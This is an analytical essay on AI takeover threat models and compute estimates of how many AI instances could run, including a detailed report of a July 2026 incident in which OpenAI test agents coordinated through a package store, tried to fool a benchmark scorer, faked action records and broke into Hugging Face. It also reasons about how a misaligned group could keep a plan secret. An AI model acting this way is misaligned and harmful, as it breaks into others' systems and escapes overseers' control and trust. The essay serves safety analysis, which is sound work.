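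In Karnofsky's scenario, these copies start by doing useful work such as scientific research. People cannot oversee so many of them. The copies coordinate, move their resources to physical sites where humans cannot interfere, and defeat humanity from there.

How much 300 million copies could do depends heavily on λ. On a single joint project, they would do 300 million times as much as one copy if λ is 1, about 860,000 times as much if it is 0.7, and about 17,000 times as much if it is 0.5. The last figure is similar to a large company whose employees lose nothing by working together. The copies could avoid much of this loss by splitting into teams with separate projects. With λ at 0.5, 300,000 teams of 1,000 would together do as much as 9.5 million copies working without loss. But a takeover may require those projects to fit together, and no experiment has measured λ at close to this scale.

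Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made a more urgent argument in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In the text he published with Wiblin, he defines an AI takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and making the decisions that matter on Earth, as humans do today. Anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military.

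In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano says that four years of progress at the rate seen since 2018 could lead to billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. In El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), he describes AI as a "second species", more numerous and more intelligent than people. His argument combines numbers with ability and speed. If each system outperforms the best humans, W and N* are both much smaller than in Karnofsky's scenario.

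Christiano also sees a substantial risk long before there are billions of such systems. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he put the risk of a takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He says in the lectures that any such number is a subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model or set of comparable past events to derive it from.

He describes a near-term danger that a small takeover could grow into a large one. El Diario de Sonora reports his example of an AI that takes control of a company, spreads across the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies. In that case the instances can start below the threshold, because each success gives them the means to run more copies. The growing group of 125 agents above is a simple version of this.

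The AI systems might also gain time by creating confusion. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that they could set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut the systems down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether AI had caused the problem or whether the government or technology companies were abusing AI. This confusion increases T in the formula and so lowers N*.

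The weakest part of this argument is the claim that an incident would keep growing. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, a commentary broadly sympathetic to Christiano, thezvi (2026) calls this claim a crux for many people and doubts that they believe it. The commentary lists several ways an incident could stop early. An AI that cheated to get a high score might lose interest in further control once it had the score, or it might hold back because of the risks. People might also notice while they could still reverse the damage.

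Christiano considers the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face close to what a takeover attempt would look like. According to Wiblin's introduction to the lectures, the main differences were that the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles and did not want to take over completely. Those differences are large, since a group that doesn't want to keep growing won't cross a threshold just because it can.

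### Whether a takeover would need such numbers

Karnofsky's conclusion may not depend on hundreds of millions of copies, and it is unclear how anyone could put so many to work at once. A manager who suddenly got a million new employees would first have to decide what they would do and who would supervise them. New products need manufacturing, trials and regulatory approval, and more researchers can shorten these stages only a little. More capable AI systems could do some of the managing, and scientific research may divide into separate projects more easily than other work. Even so, the number of copies that would be useful could be much smaller than the number the hardware can run.

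Fewer instances might be enough if they start from a good position. In a race between the United States and China, for example, governments might build isolated research sites with their own power supply and protection against attack. An AI installed there would already have much of what Karnofsky's copies have to acquire. W would be lower, and the risk would depend more on where the instances run and what they control than on how many there are.

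Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect any period in which the number of instances is the limiting factor to be short. The book's website explains why on a page titled *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?* Once computers can do something at all, they can usually do it at enormous scale soon afterwards. For example, speech recognition was limited to the most expensive computers for only a few years. A company that releases a new model immediately starts as many instances as its customers need. The page gives a guess of around 200,000 instances of GPT-5 running at any given time in August 2025. It concludes that soon after there is an AI that could take over with a million instances, a million will be running.

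The formula for N* supports this argument, because a modest improvement in the model can make up for a large shortage of instances. If λ is 0.5, 200,000 instances can do a job that now takes a million once W has fallen by a factor of about 2.2. If better models halved W every six months, that would take seven months.

But *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that today's instances don't all work together. Most answer separate customers and have no information about each other. Before they could act as a group of 200,000, they would need a way to communicate and a reason to abandon their tasks. New instances also need chips and memory, so a group can grow within minutes only if it controls hardware that is idle or that it can take from other uses. The argument shows that a shortage of copies would be a fragile safeguard, but it doesn't show that a million copies would act together as soon as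 they existed.

*The IABIED statement is not literally true*, written by an employee of the European AI Office in a personal capacity, describes AIs that are each about as intelligent as a clever person. One alone couldn't get past the security of a major company, but billions of them running at 100 times human speed could surpass humanity in science, economics and war. The author argues that such a collective would be a superintelligence but would probably not kill everyone if the individual AIs were as reasonable and benevolent as some people are.

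If so, developers could safely study a single instance and still not know how the collective would behave. One commenter objects that a civilisation of human-level systems differs from a single system in many ways, each of which could introduce new failures. The civilisation might create a different, much more powerful AI that is misaligned, as humans seem likely to do. The author agrees that relying on the plan would be deeply irresponsible but doesn't think its chance of failure is above 90%. Both accept that large numbers could provide the capability for a catastrophe, but they disagree about whether good behaviour in one instance would carry over to billions.

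### More participants, more chances of exposure

A larger group of instances has more members that could give a plan away. One might report it to a user, refuse in a way that someone notices, or leave a message where a monitor finds it. If each of N instances independently has a 0.1% chance of exposing the plan, the chance that it stays secret is 0.999^N, which is about 90% for 100 instances and 37% for 1,000.

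Multiplying this by the chance that the group is large enough gives a curve that rises and then falls. The illustration below uses the uncertain W from before and assumes that any exposure stops the plan.

| Participants | Chance that they are enough | Chance that the plan stays secret | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 99% | 7% |
| 100 | 16% | 90% | 14% |
| 300 | 22% | 74% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 31% | 37% | 11% |
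| 10,000 | 50% | 0.005% | 0.002% |

The most dangerous group in this case has about 300 members. A misaligned model would therefore do best to involve only some of its instances, and running more of them would add little risk from this kind of plan. The instances could also divide the work so that only a few of them know its purpose, and then only those few could reveal it.

People also have to act on a report for it to stop a plan. If they believe and act on only one report in ten, the effective rate falls to 0.01%, and a plan with 10,000 participants survives 37% of the time. The confusion that Christiano describes would have the same effect. Secrecy hardly matters if AI labour gradually comes to outweigh human labour, because that can happen openly.

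Shared weights weaken this protection much more, because whether an instance would report a plan depends partly on a disposition that all copies share. Suppose there is a 99% chance that no copy of a model would ever expose the plan and a 1% chance that each copy would do so with probability 10%. A single participant still exposes the plan 0.1% of the time on average, but the chance that 1,000 participants keep it secret rises from 37% to 99%. The chance is also 99% for 10,000 participants, which raises the chance of meeting both conditions in the last row from 0.002% to about 50%.

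Training can shift this disposition in every copy at once, as may have happened when Zarov and colleagues' agents became less likely to report a takeover or a cyberattack. Exposure from outside the group, such as by a person who reads the logs, doesn't depend on the agents' dispositions and can still become more likely as the group grows. But a monitor that is another copy of the model may have the same reasons to stay silent.

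### Copies that restrain one another

Well-behaved instances might be able to stop a bad one as well as report it, in which case adding instances would add defenders. The blog post *“Redundant” AI alignment*, by quevivasbien, models this with n AIs whose capabilities are independent draws from the same distribution. Each may try to escape human control, and the others can stop it if their combined capabilities exceed its own.

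The result depends on how well the defenders cooperate. If they can't cooperate at all, only the most capable AI can escape, because every other AI faces a stronger opponent. The chance of catastrophe is then the chance that the most capable AI turns bad. Adding AIs doesn't reduce that chance, and it increases it if more capable AIs are more likely to turn bad. If the defenders' capabilities add up, adding AIs almost always reduces the risk.

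Between these extremes, the post models the combined strength of M defenders as the sum of their capabilities divided by M^c, where c is the cost of collaboration. If the defenders are equally capable, this is M^(1 − c) times the strength of one. So c corresponds to 1 − λ, and Ord's range for λ would put c between 0.3 and 0.5. The post also multiplies the defenders' strength by a factor a, which is below 1 if escaping is easier than stopping an escape. The post describes this as the more likely case, because a bad AI can hide its intentions until a good moment.

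The post then simulates the model with a range of plausible values. Each AI has a 5% chance of turning bad on average, c ranges from 0 to 1, and the median of a is about 0.37. When the AIs have fairly similar capabilities, the chance of catastrophe with ten of them is at most 15%, with 95% confidence. With 200, it is very likely to be 1% or less. Once a long period of improvement has made their capabilities more unequal, the chance is quite likely to exceed 10% even with 200. The post therefore recommends redundancy for the early stages of superhuman AI and predicts that it will become less effective over time, possibly quickly.

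These values are the blogger's guesses, and the post leaves open what happens if bad AIs conceal their attempt and cooperate, or if capabilities are not independent. Both questions matter when instances share weights. Copies of one model have the same basic capability, which at first helps the defenders. If λ is 0.5 and a is 0.37, eight well-behaved copies are enough to stop one bad copy.

But if several copies turn bad and work together, they also benefit from numbers. Under the same assumptions, they can resist all the others once they make up about 12% of the total. Because this threshold is a share, running more copies doesn't change it. If each copy turned bad independently with probability 5%, the chance that at least 12 of 100 did so would be 0.4%, and the chance for at least 120 of 1,000 would be negligible. If instead a shared flaw had a 5% chance of turning all the copies bad together,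 that chance would be the same for any number of copies, and there would be no defenders left.

*The IABIED statement is not literally true* considers a failure of this kind, in which one input makes every instance misbehave. The author suggests that each instance could use slightly different filters and rephrase its input, and expects that the instances that notice the problem would then outnumber those affected. This could work against an attack that depends on exact wording. It is less promising against a flaw in the weights, because varying the prompts did little to make copies' errors differ in Beaumaster and Schrater's experiments.

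The number of different models may therefore matter more for restraint than the number of instances. Kokotajlo describes a future in which one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs. He thinks this amounts to about ten minds whose values decide almost everything. Ten independent minds would fit the blog post's smaller simulation, where the chance of catastrophe could still be as high as 15%. Even that figure assumes that AIs from different companies turn bad independently and that none is far more capable than the rest.

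## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hundreds of them worked together, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other. The attack is the most detailed evidence so far of what large numbers of copies do once they can communicate.

Two accounts of the attack appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's report has 37 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and an analysis by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, has 91.

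The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, which it must exploit to retrieve a piece of hidden data called a flag. METR reports an estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the vulnerability doesn't lead to the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer, but they all installed software from the same internal package store, where they could leave messages for one another.

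### From a request for help to an attack

On the evening of 8 July, about a day after the first agents started, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help in the package store. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Within six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. For the next few days, they worked mostly on finding a way to fool this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

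About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it its notes, and the second agent became the main coordinator. METR estimates that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents often passed parts of their assignments to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

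The founder had also asked whether anyone had login credentials for Hugging Face, where records of earlier tests might be stored. On 10 July, another agent found working credentials on the public internet and shared them. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. By the afternoon, about 700 agents were taking part, and about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

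At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time. The attack's eleven most important coordinators had all stopped by early that day. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about later activity, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

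### What the investigators had to work with

METR reconstructed these events from about 1,300 transcripts, which include the models' written reasoning, and from 1.2 million entries on the board. Most of the entries were fragments of files, and reassembling them produced more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents. To check whether any transcripts were missing, the investigators traced 100 random messages and identified the likely author of 99. They estimate that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts contain entries that agents had faked, but all the fakes METR found were small tests.

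No team could have read all of this in the six days the investigators spent at OpenAI, so they gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and METR can't rule out that it gave a misleading picture. The figure of 700 attackers comes from its classification of the transcripts. OpenAI limited the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published analysis. METR says that, apart from the removals disclosed in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

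### The chance of a first message

A single message started the main board, but agents repeatedly found ways to communicate. Five hours earlier, other agents from the same launch had begun using a different board, which the agent that started the main board did not know about. OpenAI's agents had been leaving notes for one another in training runs since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June that staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. On-call staff decided the test could continue. Heavy use by agents then caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the package store, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were communicating again within a day.

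By a rough estimate, a launch one-tenth the size would have had an 18% chance of producing at least one board. This assumes that agents started boards at random, at a rate proportional to the number of agents, and that a full-size launch would produce about two on average, based on the two boards seen in one launch. The 95% interval for that average is 0.24 to 7.2, which puts the smaller launch's chance between 2% and 51%. The higher values seem more likely, since boards had also appeared in May and June, and agents that found an existing board had no need to start another.

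The random model leaves out a common cause. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and part of that training took place while the earlier board was in use. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model. OpenAI believes the habit came from training in which agents were supposed to work together. Erasing the board did not remove the habit from the weights, which every copy of the model shared.

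The choice of tasks also mattered. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If OpenAI had assigned the same number of agents to every task, leaving them out would have reduced the number of agents launched by only 22%. But it would have removed most of the agents that had a reason to ask for help.

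### Why almost every agent on the board joined

The number of agents posting on the board doubled about every half hour for the first three hours, then grew by less than half over the next three. Much of the later growth came after OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. The reproduction number, R0, must have been above 1 at the start, but nobody can calculate it from these figures because agents found the board by looking through the package store rather than through contact with a particular agent. The earlier board never became as popular, though it was available to the same agents.

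Before the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them joined the attack, although some may have taken part only briefly. The share participating rose from about 20% once an agent confirmed that it could extract files.

This does not mean that 90% of OpenAI's agents would join an attack. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, about 6% used the board and 3.5% attacked Hugging Face, and both shares would be lower if it launched more. The 533 agents had already found an unauthorised channel and stayed on it, so they were probably more willing than most to go further.

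METR had its analysis agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever was available | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
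| Reset the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, most agents joined for reasons other than an instruction from another agent. They had similar tasks and almost identical weights, shared a false belief about the scorer, and learned of the same breakthrough within a few hours. This looks more like a shared disposition with a common trigger than behavior spreading from one agent to the next.

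Messages did influence some agents. OpenAI describes one that recognised in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's system was unauthorised. It paused, but carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. METR quotes an agent that gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it."

A few agents held back or restrained others. METR found one that refused to take part, and OpenAI quotes two that rejected what they saw on the board. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea. But these agents were using a computer they had broken into, so their restraint applied only to that tactic.

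No agent reported the attack to a human. METR's search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered raising an alarm. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 0.25% chance of reporting the attack, the chance of at least one report would have been 95%. But copies of one model don't decide independently, and some of the agents that considered raising an alarm saw no easy way to reach a person. Nobody knows how many would have used a reporting channel if they'd had one.

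### What the group could do that one agent could not

METR lists results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved, even if it ran for a very long time. Agents on the board built solvable versions of many of the test's target programs, learned part of the command that runs the scorer, and developed tools for faking records of their actions. They also maintained shared tools for reaching the internet.

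Some of this work relied on agents risking their own tasks. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can never observe the scorer on its own. With the board, it could arrange for information to reach the others after it had stopped. Other experiments could crash an agent's environment or destroy the program it was supposed to attack. Some agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to take these risks. On 9 July, one agent agreed to try to force a restart of its environment and never reported back. Other agents soon posted warnings not to repeat the test.

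Suppose that one of ten methods works, and that trying any of the other nine ends an agent's run. A lone agent that picks at random has a 10% chance of success. Ten agents that pick separately have a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, but the rest learn nothing from it. If the ten try different methods in turn and report the results, they always find the one that works after at most nine failed runs, and every later agent can then use it.

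An experiment of this kind needs one agent to take the risk and another to use the result, so its collective threshold, N*, is at least two, however capable each agent is. But two is a very low threshold, and nothing in the case shows that any of the results required hundreds of agents.

The investigators say it is hard to know how difficult some of the agents' results were to achieve, or how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July, the agents still had no general way past the scorer, and OpenAI says their effort did not improve their scores. Most of the group's work for days had been based on one false belief, which none of the copies corrected.

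METR does not include the break-in at Hugging Face in its list of results that a lone agent could not have achieved. OpenAI's technical report attributes the main chain of steps in the break-in to "an instance" of the research model, which may mean that a single agent could have managed it. But the same report describes separate agents reproducing techniques and reusing credentials from the board, and METR credits the two main advances of 11 July to different agents. OpenAI's blog post also says that the agents achieved much more by pooling their work than any one of them might have alone. A single agent with much more time might still have succeeded, but OpenAI has not published a run that tests this.

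### OpenAI's explanation and Cotra's warning

OpenAI names four causes: cheating for a better score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It adds that the agents ran without many of the safeguards on its public products. Its remedies include stronger isolation, more monitoring, and training agents to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.

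*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, objects that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic. OpenAI's blog post is less complacent than this suggests. It calls the attack a "warning shot" and says current models could cause incidents in which people lose control. The commentary also criticizes OpenAI's technical report because, unlike METR's, it contains almost none of the models' own reasoning, although the blog post quotes some.

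In a personal commentary, Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR investigators, writes that she had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, or several that had started from one. Six months earlier, the publicly known cheating involved single agents editing tests or opening answer files. She writes that the attack feels more than 50% of the way from that cheating to a full AI takeover that begins inside an AI company.

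She argues that another increase of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try to keep a hidden, lasting presence inside the company. She thinks they will probably be capable of this within six months. The agents could then draw in newer models, weaken the company's security and gain control as people hand over more of the work. Each of these steps could fail. Her 50% figure describes an impression of distance, not a probability.

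Cotra and OpenAI agree on much of what happened but differ more on whether people would notice the next attempt. The July agents put a lot of work into fooling an automated scorer, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from humans. Cotra thinks they could easily have succeeded if they had focused on it. Nobody has tested that, and it matters a great deal because OpenAI's plan relies partly on monitoring what agents write as they reason.

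Outside experts also disagree. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, David Krueger, whose organisation campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, compares a swarm to a colony of bees that may be better viewed as a single mind. The July agents were less united. Some ignored requests to pause and blocked one another's work, and OpenAI says they were not a perfectly coherent intelligence. Matt Chessen of RAND told CBS News that swarms' capabilities are already ahead of people's ability to monitor them. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, is confident that people can stay in control if they regulate access to AI and its use.

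OpenAI's evidence on monitoring only partly supports Chessen. The company says its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but no such monitor was running on these tests. OpenAI largely had the monitoring already and failed to use it. However, its estimate comes from a check after the event, when it knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

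### Fewer agents, or real isolation

Nobody ran the same test with fewer agents. If participation had fallen in proportion to the number of agents launched, a launch one-tenth the size would have put about 120 agents on the board and about 70 in the attack. Participation could have fallen faster, because a board with fewer members has fewer useful messages to keep new arrivals there.

Whether 120 agents would have been enough depends on how rare the key discoveries were. Suppose the attack needed three discoveries and each agent on the board had a 1 in 1,200 chance of making each one. A group of 1,200 would make all three 25% of the time, and a group of 120 less than 0.1% of the time. If the chance were 1 in 120 instead, the larger group would almost always succeed and the smaller one would succeed 25% of the time.

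Some discoveries were clearly not that rare. At least three agents appear to have faked records of their actions before the group adopted a shared technique for doing so. OpenAI reports that two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. The main coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts." Fewer agents would probably have made these discoveries too, though perhaps later. The advances against Hugging Face itself may have been rarer, since METR traces each of the two main advances to a single agent.

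The mass exit on 12 July is the closest we have to a test with fewer agents. Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply afterwards, but the loss of the group's coordinators and the attack's failure to produce what the agents were looking for may also have contributed. The remaining agents were still dangerous. They gained administrator access to OpenAI's package store on 13 July, and by 19 July agents had gained the same level of access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The remaining agents had the larger group's notes and tools, so these breaches don't show what a small group could do from scratch.

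Fully isolating the same number of agents from each other would have removed the message board, and with it the shared credentials, the assignments and the experiments that ruined one agent's run for the benefit of others. The isolation would have had to cover more than the package store, because some agents also exchanged files through outside services. It would also have had to separate later agents from earlier ones. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access, which a limit on how many agents run at once would not have prevented.

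Isolation would not have stopped agents with impossible tasks from looking for ways to cheat, and when many agents run at once, they test every barrier many times. If each of 20,000 isolated agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking out, there would be an 86% chance that at least one did. However, an agent that broke out would have to find every later step without help from the others.

OpenAI could also have kept the number of agents the same and made each one less likely to misbehave. After the attack, it measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. With the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold reduction would lower the chance that any agent makes a first attempt as much as launching 200 agents instead of 20,000. The reduction might be smaller on tasks that prompt misbehavior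 in a different way, because OpenAI measured it on the test where the problem had already appeared.

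## How many instances the available compute can run

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. How many it could have launched depends on how much arithmetic its chips can do and how much each instance needs. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of instances, N:

N = (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation) ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second per instance)

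Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful work. Producing a token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. Active parameters are the weights the model uses to produce that token, and many large models use only some of their weights each time.

For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, do 3 × 10^19 useful operations a second at 30% utilisation. A model with 10^11 (100 billion) active parameters needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so the chips produce 150 million tokens a second. If each instance works at 50 tokens a second, the chips can run 3 million instances. At 10% utilisation, they can run 1 million. A model ten times as large, or instances that work ten times as fast, would cut either number to a tenth.

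The inputs are hard to estimate for real models. For GPT-5, Epoch AI assumes 50 to 300 billion active parameters and a utilisation of 5% to 30%. Together, these ranges leave the number of instances uncertain by a factor of 36, even for someone who knows exactly how many chips OpenAI has.

### The hardware of the leading companies

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025. It measures this in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. The last column of the table is an illustration that applies the formula to the model above, at 10% utilisation and 50 tokens a second, and assumes that each developer uses all its hardware to run instances.

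| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% interval | Possible instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 17 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 16 million |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 12 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 10 million |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 6 million |

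In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power to run models for customers and the rest for research and training. The half used for customers could have run about 9 million instances of the example model. With Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-5, the estimate ranges from 1.5 million to 52 million. By the same formula, 20,000 agents need about 2,000 H100s, or 0.1% of the computing power OpenAI had half a year before the attack.

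The developers in the table use only part of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the global total at around 20 million H100 equivalents, which could run 200 million instances of the example model.

Counting tokens gives a rough check on the number of instances. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 generated 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025, which would keep 4.4 million instances running around the clock at 50 tokens a second each. This is over 20 times the guess of 200,000 on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*. Some of the gap could come from input tokens, which the model processes much faster than it generates output.

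### Memory and long contexts

The formula covers only arithmetic, but memory can also limit the number of instances. The hypothetical chip in AI 2027's worked example has room for 440 contexts of 20,000 tokens each. To add one token to every context, it reads all 16 terabytes of weights and caches. It can read 720 terabytes a second, so each instance runs at 45 tokens a second.

If the contexts were 200,000 tokens long, each cache would take up ten times as much memory and only 44 would fit. The speed would stay the same, because the chip would still read 16 terabytes per step. An agent that has filled its context with files and search results can therefore take up as much memory as ten agents with short contexts.

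The chip's arithmetic speed can also be the tighter limit, even in this example. At 45 tokens a second each, 440 instances produce 19,800 tokens a second. With 10 trillion parameters, each token takes 2 × 10^13 operations, so the chip needs to do about 4 × 10^17 operations a second. AI 2027 rates the chip as equivalent to 100 H100s, or 10^17 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. It might be four times as fast with the 4-bit numbers used in this example. It would then need nearly 100% utilisation to run all 440 instances. At 30% utilisation, it would run about 130.

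The lower of the two limits sets the number of instances. When that is the memory limit, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data, which the formula represents as low utilisation. Estimates for long-running agents should therefore assume lower utilisation than estimates for short chats.

Long reasoning lengthens the context too, because the model's reasoning goes into the cache. It also makes each task take longer, so the same number of instances gets less done.

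### Running copies on the hardware that trained the model

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the hardware that trained it can run a large population afterwards. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training data, three times as many as running the model. If training on D tokens takes T seconds, the same hardware at the same utilisation can later run

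N = 3D ÷ (T × tokens per second per instance).

The number of parameters cancels out of an estimate of how many instances the training hardware can run, because a larger model needs proportionally more compute both to train and to run. For example, if a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, the same hardware can then run about 210,000 instances at 50 tokens a second each. If utilisation is only a third as high when the chips run the model as when they train it, the number falls to about 70,000.

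Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) similarly estimates that the hardware for a frontier training run could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. It projects that this number will reach many millions within a few years as models grow. In the formula above, the number would grow this way if developers trained on more tokens without taking more time.

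A company that rents its chips might spend its whole budget on training and have no money left to run copies, though investors would probably pay for the same amount of hardware again if the model proved as useful as a skilled worker. A more lasting constraint is that the company has other uses for its chips. AI 2027 assumes that in late 2027 the leading company uses only 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers. It uses 35% for their experiments, 22% to generate training data and 20% for training, since more researchers would be of little use without chips to test their ideas.

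### How Karnofsky's 300 million has aged

In 2022, Karnofsky estimated about 300 million copies by dividing the operations needed for training by those needed to run one copy. He took both numbers from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing power that human-level AI would need partly by comparison with the brain. His figure for running one copy, 10^14 operations a second, is a tenth of the report's central estimate. His figure for training, 10^30 operations, is about ten times what the report expected to be available in 2036.

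The compute needed to run an instance still looks reasonable. At 50 tokens a second, an instance of the example model does 10^13 useful operations a second. At 10% utilisation, that takes up 10^14 operations a second of the chip's rated speed.

Karnofsky's estimate of training compute has held up less well. AI 2027 expected the largest training runs to reach about 2 × 10^28 operations by early 2027, a fiftieth of his number. If a model trained with that much compute turned out to be as capable as a person, the same division would give about 6 million copies running for a year. Human-level AI that arrives early, after less training than Karnofsky assumed, would therefore start with fewer copies.

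The hardware for his scenario doesn't exist yet. Repeating a training run of 10^30 operations within a year, at 30% utilisation, would take over 100 million H100s, about five times the world's current total. AI 2027 projected that the world would have roughly 100 million by the end of 2027.

He also assumed that one copy does the work of one person. The actual ratio depends on how fast the copy runs and how much it has to reason, and either could change the equivalent workforce by more than a factor of ten.

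### Forecasts of AI populations

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has described a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how large its population could become. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, is limiting chip production, so they use projected memory shipments to estimate how many chips manufacturers can build. They conclude that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models, or billions based on cheaper ones. Delays in building data centres could push this back.

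The formula gives a similar range. A hundred million H100s at 10% utilisation could run a billion instances of the example model, or 100 million of a model ten times as large.

Other forecasts count workers instead of instances. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that there were only 6.8 million "AI workers" worldwide in early 2026. One of its methods divides the AI industry's revenue by the price of the tokens one worker would use. Each worker runs 40 hours a week at 100 tokens a second, which comes to 57.6 million tokens a month. Together they would generate about 13 trillion tokens a day, less than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone in 2025. The revenue method leaves out free use, which may explain some of the difference.

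Christiano gives the largest figure, billions of instances. According to the introduction to his lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), that many could be running soon if progress speeds up as AI takes over AI research.

| Forecast | Date | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 2022 | Copies of the first human-level AI, around 2036 | About 300 million for a year |
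| Forethought | March 2025 | Copies that the hardware for one training run could run | Hundreds of thousands, later many millions |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | AI researchers inside one company during 2027 | 300,000 to 600,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | Worker equivalents that OpenAI could deploy | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* | March 2026 | Worker equivalents worldwide | 6.8 million |
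| Li and Bye | October 2026 | Agents that two years' new hardware could run | Tens to hundreds of millions, or billions of cheaper ones |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Agents better than the best humans at almost everything | Billions |

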